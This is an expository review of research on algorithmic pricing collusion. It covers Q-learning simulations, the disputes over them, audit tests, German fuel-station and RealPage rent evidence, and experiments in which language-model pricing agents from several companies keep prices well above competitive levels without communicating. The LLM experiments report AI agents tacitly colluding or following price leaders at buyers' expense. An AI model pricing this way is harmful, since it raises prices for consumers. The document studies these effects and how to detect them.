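$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + 1}.$$

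Here $a = 2$ is the quality of each product, $\mu = 1/4$ measures how much customers' tastes differ, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. A cheaper seller wins more customers, but not all of them. If both charge the competitive price, each earns 0.223 per period. If both charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.338. If one drops to the competitive price while its rival stays at the monopoly price, it earns 0.368 and the rival earns 0.118, so each seller has an incentive to undercut the other.

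The sellers start with none of this information. Each seller uses *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error, and keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of how much profit it will make, now and later, if it charges price $a$ in situation $s$. The situation consists only of the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 225 possible pairs and 15 prices to choose from, so the table has 3,375 cells.

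After each period, the algorithm updates the cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The term in square brackets is the profit $\pi$ just earned plus the best estimate for the new situation $s'$, multiplied by the discount factor $\delta = 0.95$. The learning rate $\alpha$, typically 0.15, sets how far the old estimate moves towards this total. Suppose a seller's estimate for a price cut is 6.40. The cut earns a good profit of 0.35 but leads to a situation whose best estimate is only 6.20. The term in brackets is then 0.35 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.24, and the estimate falls to about 6.38. In this way, a seller can learn that a price cut is a bad idea even though it is profitable at first.

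The algorithm also has to try prices that look bad, in case its estimates are wrong. In period $t$ it picks a price at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. At the researchers' usual $\beta$ of 0.000004, it chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million. A session ended once both sellers' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

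The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and ran 1,000 sessions of each. The average collusion index Δ was between 70% and 90% throughout. At their usual settings it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Δ was still 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, which suggests that a large capability lead might not stop suppliers of AI agents from colluding. Collusion weakened more when one seller entered and left the market at random, with Δ falling below 60% and many price cuts becoming profitable.

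### One forced price cut

The researchers tested whether the threat of punishment was keeping prices high. They waited until the algorithms' strategies had stopped changing, forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, and then let both set prices using the strategies they had learned.

In sessions where both sellers had settled at about 1.78, one was forced to charge 1.66. By the demand formula, its profit rose from about 0.32 to 0.35. In the next period, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 on average. The seller that made the first cut also lowered its price, to about 1.58, and earned only about 0.25. It did so before seeing any response from the rival, which suggests that it had learned to expect one. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The first cut reduced the seller's total discounted profit by about 3% on average and was unprofitable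 in 98% of these cases.

The punishment is milder than in the simplest model of tacit collusion, where the price war is permanent. No permanent price war appeared in the experiment, probably because a single random price would have ended the cooperation for good.

The researchers also ran separate tests without memory and with little patience, since collusion needs both. An algorithm with no memory can't punish a price cut because it has no record of one. An impatient algorithm gives little weight to later profit, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter it from cutting prices. Without memory, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. With memory but a discount factor of 0.35, Δ was 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for 12 percentage points of that. If the algorithms were bad at finding profitable price cuts, they should have missed them in these tests too. Learning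 is easier without memory because the table has only 15 cells, but the impatient algorithm had to fill in all 3,375 and its profits were still close to the competitive level.

### Too slow to matter?

At the midpoint of the range of settings, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That would be more than 2,300 years if they changed prices once a day, or about 19 months if they changed them every minute.

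In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue that this makes the experiment a poor guide to practice. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 165 periods account for at least 99.9% of a seller's discounted profit, and the algorithms price at random for nearly all of that time. They earn more than the competitive profit during those periods only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price. If the prices were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn about a quarter less than competing.

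A discount factor of 0.95 is far too low for a firm that changes its prices every minute, since no firm values next minute's profit 5% less than this minute's. But when den Boer and colleagues simplified the market to two prices and raised the discount factor towards 1, the share of sessions that ended in collusion fell towards zero, because the algorithms stopped experimenting before they had learned accurate estimates.

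Firms could train their algorithms in a simulation before using them. Calvano and colleagues tested how much of the training would carry over to a new rival by pairing each trained algorithm with a new partner. Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the algorithms had learned was specific to their old partner. The algorithms then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. An unfamiliar rival disrupted the collusion, which gives the entrant test some support, but users would have to look for the disruption quickly. Den Boer and colleagues object that a firm can't learn its customers' demand in a simulation. They leave open whether faster algorithms could solve the problem, and Frick later found that a more advanced kind learns to collude much faster.

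They also asked why a firm would choose Q-learning, and tested it against Exp3, a well-known rule that gradually favours whichever prices have earned the most. The comparison used a discount factor of 0.9999 and measured profit over the whole span that mattered to the sellers, about 84,500 periods. Two Q-learning sellers each gained 49% of the distance from competitive to monopoly profit. When one switched to Exp3, it gained 62% and the other gained 26%. At these settings, Q-learning is still choosing prices at random 71% of the time at the end of that span. The comparison therefore shows that Q-learning forgoes a lot of profit while it learns, but not that a fully trained algorithm would be easy to beat.

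The sellers also used the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and started at the same moment. The version of *Artificial Collusion* that *Management Science* published in 2026 concludes that so much synchronisation suggests that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. That may be too strong, since firms could buy the same software from the same company. But the objection matters for AI agents, because agents built independently by different suppliers would be less alike than these sellers' algorithms.

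Den Boer and colleagues expect that someone could build a pricing algorithm that colludes with willing rivals and competes well against the rest. To show that such an algorithm is a real threat, they say, researchers should test it with random demand that the sellers don't know in advance, let the sellers start at different times, and measure the profit that firms care about.

### High prices by mistake

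A second dispute is whether the algorithms collude or merely fail to compete. In the market with two prices, den Boer and colleagues could list all 256 pairs of strategies and check each outcome. About 43% of sessions ended in a collusive equilibrium, in which sellers punish price cuts, and about 4% ended with both sellers always competing. In the other 53%, at least one seller could have done better by changing its strategy. Yet both sellers were charging the monopoly price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices were not part of a collusive equilibrium. When the algorithms experimented for longer, the share of sessions ending in a collusive equilibrium rose to about 55%.

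They also show that a forced price cut can be misleading. Suppose seller 1 charges the low price only after it has undercut seller 2, and seller 2 charges the low price only after seller 1 has undercut it. If the researchers force seller 1 to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, which looks like punishment. But seller 2 is missing an easy profit, because it could undercut seller 1 whenever it liked without being punished.

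This is a good reason to test both sellers, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the original results. If such lopsided pairs were common, many of the forced price cuts would have been profitable, because in each such pair the cut had about a one-half chance of falling on the seller that could undercut freely. More than 95% of cuts were unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues also calculated each seller's best possible reply to its rival. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were playing their best reply, and across all sessions the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%.

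Other researchers found high prices where collusion was impossible. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes used algorithms that had no memory or cared only about current profit, and these still settled on prices well above cost. When the algorithms also calculated what they would have earned at other prices, they competed. Abada and Lambin studied algorithms with too little memory to punish rivals, and traced their high prices to too little experimentation.

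Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that the outcome depends on how an algorithm experiments. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had set all the starting estimates far too high. Each price the algorithm tries therefore does worse than estimated, and it switches to another until its estimates are realistic. After that, nothing prompts it to keep experimenting, even if it rejected undercutting too early because its rival happened to be trying a low price at the same time.

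They ran both methods in the same market, with identical products that cost 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Algorithms without memory settled well above cost when they started with high estimates, but almost always settled at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when they experimented at random. Impatient algorithms with a memory showed the same contrast. Patient ones that experimented at random earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts. Calvano and colleagues point out that the algorithms that computed what other prices would have earned still learned to collude when collusion was feasible, even though their designers had set them up to expect competitive rivals.

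Both sides accept that poor experimentation can produce high prices by mistake. The reply makes a good case that this isn't the full explanation. It is still puzzling that, as Epivent and Lambin found, the algorithms of the 2020 experiment also punish a rival for *raising* its price. Some textbook punishment strategies do this too, but it is odd for a seller whose only concern is being undercut.

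Customers pay too much whether high prices result from a mistake or from the threat of punishment for price cuts, but the remedies differ. A better algorithm would undercut rivals that set high prices by mistake, but it would gain nothing by undercutting rivals that punish price cuts effectively.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that banning algorithms that punish rivals might not be enough to prevent collusion. In the paper's main model, two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. The first seller uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which in the long run earns almost as much as the best single price would have. Such algorithms are common and look competitive. The second seller then draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the first seller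 does, so it can't be threatening anyone.

For example, suppose a customer will pay up to $100 and the product costs nothing to supply. The second seller charges $100 on 37% of days. On the others it charges between $37 and $100, and it chooses the odds so that the probability of its price being above any amount $x$ in that range is $37/x$. If the first seller charges $x$, it earns

$$x \times \frac{37}{x} = 37$$

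dollars a day on average, whatever $x$ is. At $50 it makes the sale on 74% of days, and just under $100 it makes the sale on 37% of days. Undercutting therefore gains it nothing, and the second seller can adjust the odds slightly so that a price just under $100 is best. Once the first seller has learned to charge that, the second makes the sale on the other 63% of days, at an average price of about $58. It also earns about $37 a day, and the average customer pays about $74.

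The second seller would earn more if it could charge $99 every day while the first stayed just above it. But the first seller's algorithm would learn to undercut $99, and prices would fall. The second seller holds back because it expects this reaction, but the reaction would be ordinary competition, so the arrangement is somewhere between tacit collusion and independent high pricing. If the first seller uses a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, the second can draw its prices from a distribution that gives neither seller a reason to switch algorithms. If both use the stricter kind, prices become competitive.

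The result comes from a simple market with two sellers and fixed demand, so it doesn't show that such prices are common. But it means that inspecting each supplier's algorithm for threats could miss a problem that arises from how two harmless-looking algorithms interact.

### Algorithms compared with people

People also collude tacitly, so it isn't obvious that algorithms make collusion worse. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, tested both in the same market. It has 60 simulated customers, who buy from the cheapest seller and pay at most 4. Sellers have no costs and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. The human sellers, recruited at the University of Düsseldorf, played three games for money, lasting 25, 17 and 11 rounds. They faced new opponents in each game and could not communicate.

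| Sellers in the market | Algorithms' average price | People's average price, first game | People's average price, third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3.97 | 2.14 | 2.84 |
| Three | 2.26 | 1.57 | 2.40 |

Profit rises in proportion to price in this market, so two algorithms reached a Δ of 0.99, compared with 0.61 for two experienced people. With three sellers, the algorithms did better than beginners, but people had caught up by the third game, after 42 rounds of practice. The algorithms had trained against each other for at least 100,000 rounds.

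Werner also had people play against the best of the trained algorithms. Its strategy, known as *win-stay, lose-shift*, was to charge 4 if everyone charged 4 in the last round, charge 1 after any deviation, and return to 4 only once everyone had charged 1. One person and one algorithm reached an average price of 2.61, about the same as two people. In markets with three sellers, the average was 1.86 with three people, 1.32 with two people and one algorithm, and 2.48 with one person and two algorithms. The drop to 1.32 was only marginally significant, but the algorithm's strategy could explain it. If either person charged 2 after a deviation, the algorithm would stay at 1, and the two people might never discover how to get it back to 4.

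Prices may therefore be no higher in a market where only some sellers use such software than in one where none do, and the harm may appear only when most sellers have adopted it. Evidence from German filling stations is relevant to this question.

### Retraining one seller

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, first shows that checking what information an algorithm uses isn't enough to rule out collusion. Harrington had suggested that, in a market this simple, regulators could forbid algorithms to base their prices on a rival's past prices. Courthoud gave each algorithm a memory of only its own last price, and prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When one seller cut its price, the rival didn't react because it couldn't see the cut, but the first seller lowered its own price even further in the next period and lost money. Its algorithm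 had learned to punish its own price cuts, which made every cut it tried look unprofitable.

Courthoud then proposes testing for collusion by letting two algorithms settle, freezing one, and making the other learn again from the beginning. If the frozen seller always charges the competitive price, the retrained one can't do better than compete, so its profit stays the same. When the frozen seller had learned to collude, the retrained one found a way to exploit it and earned more. This happened both with algorithms that punished themselves and with those that watched each other.

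The test misses perfect collusion, because each seller is already making its best possible reply to the other and gains nothing from retraining. A rival stuck at a high price by mistake would fail the test, because it is easy to exploit. A higher profit after retraining therefore shows that a seller had missed a chance to earn more, but not that the sellers were colluding. A forced price cut is better at detecting well-enforced collusion, and an auditor could use both tests.

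Firms would be reluctant to retrain their algorithms in a real market, because the random prices this requires lose money and all their rivals would have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud also tried retraining an algorithm on records of its own past experiments. The retrained algorithm chose more competitive prices when its rival had been colluding, and found no better strategy when its rival had been competing. But the records gave noisy results, and where the algorithms could see each other's prices, the new strategy did not earn significantly more.

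An auditor with copies of two suppliers' AI agents would have an easier time, because she could freeze one and train the other in a simulated market. She could reward the second agent for winning users and see whether it wins them by passing on value it used to divert. This version of the entrant test wouldn't need a real newcomer, but its result would depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones.

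## Pricing software at German filling stations

Pricing software that learns from experience became widely available to German filling stations in 2017, which let economists check whether it raises prices in a real market as well as in simulations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) tracks pump prices across the country, using the reports that stations must send to a public authority as soon as they change a price. It measures each station's margin, the amount by which its price exceeds the wholesale price.

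### Finding the stations that had adopted

Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the researchers inferred which ones did from how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the paper, describe the method in a summary of the accepted version. The researchers tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to the oil price and to the local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply, which they treated as a break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were starting to sell the software widely.

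Comparing adopters with other stations would still be misleading. A manager might buy the software because a new competitor has cut her margins, and the software would then look less profitable than it is. The researchers therefore used decisions by the brand's headquarters as an *instrument*, something that affects whether a station adopts but has no other effect on its margins. A brand such as Shell or Aral may train its stations to use new technology or help pay for it, regardless of local conditions. The researchers couldn't observe these decisions either, so they instead used the share of the brand's stations that seemed to have adopted.

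Suppose 60% of one brand's stations adopt the software and 20% of another's do, and average margins rise by 6% more at the first brand. If the software is the only reason for the difference, 40 percentage points of extra adoption raised the average margin by 6%, so adopting raises a station's margin by 15% (6% divided by 0.4).

### Margins where every station adopted

| Stations | Change in margin |
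|---|---|
| All adopters | up about 15% |
| Adopters with no local rival | no increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, only some of which adopt | no increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, all of which adopt | up almost 40% |

The last figure is less certain than the others. Clark and Ershov give "almost 40 percent", but the notice for a later talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30%. One of the 2020 working papers reported 28% for pairs of stations, and another draft, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), reported 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, which adds €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

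The stations without local rivals are the best evidence that competition weakened. If the software raised margins by predicting demand better, it should have raised margins there too. These stations also support the instrument's validity. A brand might change other policies when it rolls out the software, but such changes would probably have raised margins at its isolated stations as well. This matters because, as *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) points out, the effects in the 2020 version were statistically significant only with the instrument.

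In the 2020 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. Better forecasting should have raised margins sooner, so Assad and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had gradually learned not to compete. After both stations in a pair adopted the software, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to follow its price rises. The more expensive station also undercut the cheaper one less often.

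Faster matching is partly a result of the method, because a quicker reaction to rivals is one of the signs used to identify adopters. That would not explain why only the response to price cuts changed. Immediate matching makes undercutting unprofitable, much as punishment does in the simulations, but a simple instruction to match the competitor's price would have the same effect without any learning.

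A year also seems too short for the kind of learning seen in the simulations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that the German stations changed prices about once an hour, or 8,760 times a year. At that rate, the algorithms of Calvano and colleagues would have needed about 97 years to settle. The German software may have learned faster because, according to its developers, it trains on past prices and sales before it sets any prices. The delay could also have a human cause, such as managers taking time to trust the software's recommendations, although the developers say that most customers let it run unattended.

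*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) identifies which software each station in Sweden used and when. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were on average somewhat lower than before, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This is consistent with the German result, because a lone adopter gained nothing there either. Three of the four major Swedish chains used rule-based algorithms from outside vendors. Among stations with a single nearby competitor, algorithms seemed to respond to price cuts faster than people did. The quick matching in Germany could therefore have come from simple rules, but they would not easily explain the year's delay.

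*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Prices were higher at first when participants could hand the decision over to it entirely, but they fell in later games, and there was only limited evidence that the algorithm promoted collusion.

### What a shared vendor gains

The researchers who studied the German stations could not see which company's software each station used. Harrington (2024) writes in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* that many German stations adopted a program from one vendor, a2i Systems. Two stations in a town might therefore have used separate algorithms that learned to avoid competing, or the same company's software might have set prices for both. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software, because the two cases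 call for different remedies.

A firm that writes its own software wants to make money by using it, whereas a vendor wants to make money by selling it. Harrington shows that when a vendor has many competing customers, raising all their prices makes its program more valuable only if the customers have coordinated their decisions to adopt it.

To see why, take a market of many small firms in which each sells

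$$q_i = a - 2p_i + P$$

units, where $p_i$ is its own price, $P$ is its rivals' average price and $a$ is the strength of demand. A unit costs 10 to supply. Demand is weak ($a = 34$) half the time and strong ($a = 46$) the other half, and only firms with software can adjust their prices to it. The table shows what happens if every firm uses the same kind of software, before any fee to the vendor.

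| Who designs the software | Price when demand is weak | Price when demand is strong | Average price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one fixed price) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Each firm, for itself | 18 | 22 | 20 | 208 |
| A vendor, for firms that decide independently | 17 | 23 | 20 | 209 |
| A vendor, for firms that agreed to adopt | 22 | 28 | 25 | 234 |

If the vendor tried to sell the last design to firms that decide independently, none would pay for it. A firm that refused could charge a fixed price of 21.25, win customers from the others and earn about 253, more than the 234 its rivals earn with the software. A higher average price helps the firms that stay out at least as much as those that buy.

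The vendor can still make prices swing more widely. A firm with a fixed price sells more when its rivals charge 23 and less when they charge 17. These effects cancel out, so wider swings do not make not buying the software any more attractive. The vendor can therefore design the software to raise prices at busy times, even if its customers never coordinate, but this design also lowers prices at quiet times and leaves the average unchanged.

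Harrington proposes a test. If the average price charged by a vendor's customers rises as more firms adopt its software, that is evidence that they agreed to adopt it. (A defendant in a case about hotel prices hired Harrington after this research began.) The German margins did rise with adoption. But the model assumes so many firms that no single one affects the vendor's design, which is a poor fit for a town with two filling stations. Separate algorithms that learned to collude could also produce the same pattern, and the German data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

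### RealPage and its landlords

In the American rental market, researchers could see who used which software. RealPage sells landlords software that recommends rents. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) alleged that RealPage had collected a huge amount of sensitive data from competing landlords. A landlord who follows its recommendations may be responding to competitors' private figures without speaking to those competitors.

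Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected records of which managers had adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019. Compared with similar buildings without the software, buildings that used it charged lower rents and filled more flats during the recession of 2008 to 2010, but charged higher rents and had more empty flats during the recovery.

To test for coordination, the researchers estimated how readily tenants switch between buildings. They then calculated the rents landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and the rents they would charge if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. The second set of rents fitted the data better. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of RealPage's program and users of its main competitor, LRO.

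RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, which left more than 95% of adopters with a single company. But RealPage said it kept the two databases separate, and rents did not rise noticeably more where the merger had increased concentration most. This suggests that shared data and a shared algorithm matter more than a shared owner, at least in the first two years.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper estimates the extra markup at $25 a month per flat, but Calder-Wang and Kim gave a figure of $53 in slides they presented six days after the date on the paper. They also stress that they can't observe an act of coordination. Pooled data could change rents even if every landlord acted alone, because each would know more about demand. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate the two effects in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

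Tenants began suing RealPage in 2022, and the Justice Department followed in 2024. The court hearing the tenants' case decided to apply the "rule of reason", which requires plaintiffs to show that an arrangement harmed competition on balance, whereas ordinary price-fixing is illegal without such proof. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court chose this standard partly because the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had not left every decision to the algorithm. The same would usually be true of people who use the same AI model.

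Both cases ended in settlements. In November 2026, Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported that the court had approved the tenants' settlement. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and a lawyer for RealPage told ProPublica that its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 includes no fine, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes, but it would change the product. RealPage would have to

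- stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent
- train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old
- estimate no geographic effects for areas smaller than a state
- remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices
- stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and discussing pricing strategies at user meetings
- accept a monitor for three years.

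These terms restrict what one landlord's data can do to another's rent, but the landlords may keep using the same algorithm.

San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have passed their own ordinances, according to JCOTS's *Algorithmic Pricing Devices Bill Study*, written for a commission of the Virginia legislature. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that pools several owners' data. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing someone into following the algorithm's recommendations. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. These laws focus on shared software, so they probably don't cover sellers whose separate algorithms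 learn not to compete.

### Different brands, same model

A user might ask her bank's AI agent and a travel site's agent to plan the same trip, without knowing that both companies built their agents on the same model. If training has biased that model toward one booking service, both agents may overlook the same cheaper hotel. They could also both miss it if they search the same incomplete database, or if one hotel chain pays commission to both companies. Ten brands that rely on two models and one hotel database therefore give her far fewer than ten independent checks.

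A shared model does have the advantage of making the agents closer in ability. A difference between their results is then better evidence of the effect of what each brand has added, as in the earlier test of Claude Code with and without Anthropic's instructions and tools.

Ideally, the user would compare her agent with two others. One from another brand that runs the same model could reveal what her own agent's brand diverts. One with a different model, different data and different commercial partners could reveal what her agent and the first one have in common. To choose them, she needs to know which model each agent runs on, where it gets its listings and who pays its supplier, and she can't learn any of this from a brand name.

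The German result gives some hope that one outsider is enough to prevent collusion, because margins did not rise in small markets where at least one station had not adopted pricing software. But relying on separate vendors could still be risky, since the stations whose margins rose may have been using different software.

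## Language models from four providers in one market

Pricing software built on a language model does not need the long training that made Q-learning look impractical. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used, and told each to maximise its long-run profit. Each copy received data from the last 100 periods and notes it had written to itself. Neither had the demand formula, and they could not communicate. Prices exceeded the competitive level within runs of 300 periods, equivalent to about ten months of daily pricing.

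The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. When the prompt included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. When it instead included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first wording and 29% with the second.

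Fish and colleagues also rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing worry about a price war. The agent then charged more, so this worry seems to be part of the cause of the high prices. Not every model behaves this way. When the consultancy Keystone ran GPT-4o and o3-mini for longer, prices settled at the competitive level.

In the main experiment, both sellers ran the same model. A user who compares agents from rival suppliers needs to know what happens when the models differ. (A seller's markup here plays the part of a supplier's diversion.)

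### Eleven combinations of four models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) expanded the market to four sellers and used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. The prompt gave each seller its costs, the number of sellers and its goal of long-run profit, but didn't mention competitors' strategies, undercutting or coordination. Each seller also saw the last 20 periods.

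With four sellers, each earns 0.08 per period at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. High prices are hard to sustain because a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34.

Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50 periods of each run. In the table, buyers' surplus is on a scale where 0 is what buyers would get at the monopoly price and 1 is what they would get at the competitive price.

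| Sellers | Mean Δ | 95% interval | Average price | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.88 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.87 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.45 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | −0.45 to 0.17 | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.85 to 0.96 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.85 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
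| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.57 | 2.06 | 0.15 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.51 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | −0.41 to 0.30 | 1.55 | 0.85 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | −0.46 to 0.22 | 1.55 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.02 | −0.29 to 0.28 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

The four GPT sellers had the highest average price in the table, despite their negative Δ. The index measures profit, which falls when competition drives prices down, but also when prices are so high that customers leave. If all four sellers charge 3.00, only 7% of potential customers buy anything under the demand formula, compared with 76% at the monopoly price. Each seller then earns 0.034, less than half the competitive profit, and Δ is about −0.4. In 14 of the 20 runs, GPT's prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. Its notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to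 the other sellers' prices, so the group followed whichever seller had moved last.

Gemini also sometimes overpriced. In every run, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Four copies of Gemini therefore chose the same price before seeing anything of each other, and in 4 of their 20 runs they settled there. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each would have earned more than twice as much by competing.

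### What mixing the models changed

Lee compared each mixed market with the average of the unmixed markets for the same models. Over all runs, the mean Δ was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in unmixed ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. Adding Gemini to Claude or DeepSeek seemed to raise Δ, and combining all four models seemed to lower it. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from its unmixed average on Lee's main test, but the market with all four models did on a second test.

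Buyers gained more from mixing models than the profit index suggests, because the index counts GPT's overpricing as a lack of collusion. The simple average of prices in the table is 2.08 for unmixed markets and 1.72 for mixed ones, and buyers' surplus averages 0.17 and 0.55 respectively. Nearly all of this gain comes from markets with GPT, where the other models kept its prices from drifting as high. Among markets without GPT, the average price falls only from 1.90 to 1.82. The gain is also somewhat inflated, because prices fell below cost in five of the runs that paired GPT with Claude or DeepSeek, which real firms could not sustain.

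The market with one seller from each company gives the most encouraging result for anyone hoping that rival suppliers' models will keep each other from colluding. Half of its runs ended near the competitive outcome, and three ended near monopoly. But when only Gemini and Claude were selling, 19 of 20 runs ended near monopoly. These two models, with no contact except through prices, did better for the sellers than four copies of either one.

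### The leader earns less than its followers

When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, it charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. At those prices, DeepSeek sells 27% more than Gemini and earns about 18% more. In mixed markets, DeepSeek generally earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini did the most to keep prices high but profited less than the models that undercut it.

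Economists call this pattern *price leadership*. The leader holds a high price, and followers sell just below it. The pattern lasted here because the leaders rarely retaliated. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, that seller cut its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time.

That makes it doubtful whether these prices count as tacit collusion, which depends on each seller expecting punishment for undercutting. Gemini and Claude did respond to about half of new undercuts in the first 30 periods, so their rivals may have learned to avoid undercutting. But the sellers may also have simply stopped adjusting their prices. Calvano and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by forcing a price cut after prices had settled, a test Lee did not run.

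Comparing two sellers' prices would not reveal most of the excess over the competitive level because, as with shared diversion, it was common to both sellers. Gemini's price was 0.06 above DeepSeek's, so a buyer who compared them might conclude that Gemini was slightly overpriced, but DeepSeek's price was itself 0.46 above the competitive level. In the market with Gemini and Claude, the gap was 0.02 and the lower price was 0.74 above the competitive level.

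Lee's ranking of models will probably not last. The experiment used one prompt, one market and the cheapest models, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each combination had 20 runs, and many of the intervals are wide. Runs of the same combination often split between very high and very low prices, so few were close to the average.

### Why another experiment found collusion fragile

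In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that differences between agents do weaken collusion. They used a small open model from DeepSeek in the two-seller market, where the competitive price is 1.47, and ran each pairing 10 times.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both told to value future profit | 1.80 | 22% |
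| Both told to value only today's profit | 1.47 | 0% |
| One of each | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient language model and trained Q-learning algorithm that kept learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Both patient, one with a model less than half the size | 1.78 | 21% |

None of these pairs combines models from two suppliers. The last pair comes closest, with two sizes of model from the same family, but the difference in size barely lowered the price. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow, much as in Lee's mixed markets.

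The effect of patience also looks different by Lee's method. Prices in the two unmixed markets were 22% and 0% above the competitive price, an average of 11%. The mixed pair's price was 10% above it, about what one would expect from replacing a patient seller with an impatient one, so the mismatch itself seems to have had very little effect. Keppo and colleagues did not test a pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices, so it isn't clear whether the difference in access to data or the missing information itself lowered the price.

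Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. Replacing one with an impatient seller lowered the average price to 2.00, which the researchers count as weaker collusion. But if both sellers charge the average price, the demand formula gives a Δ of about 0.14 for the first pair and 0.96 for the second. On that assumption, mixing lowered the price but brought the sellers closer to monopoly profit, so whether it weakened collusion depends on the measure.

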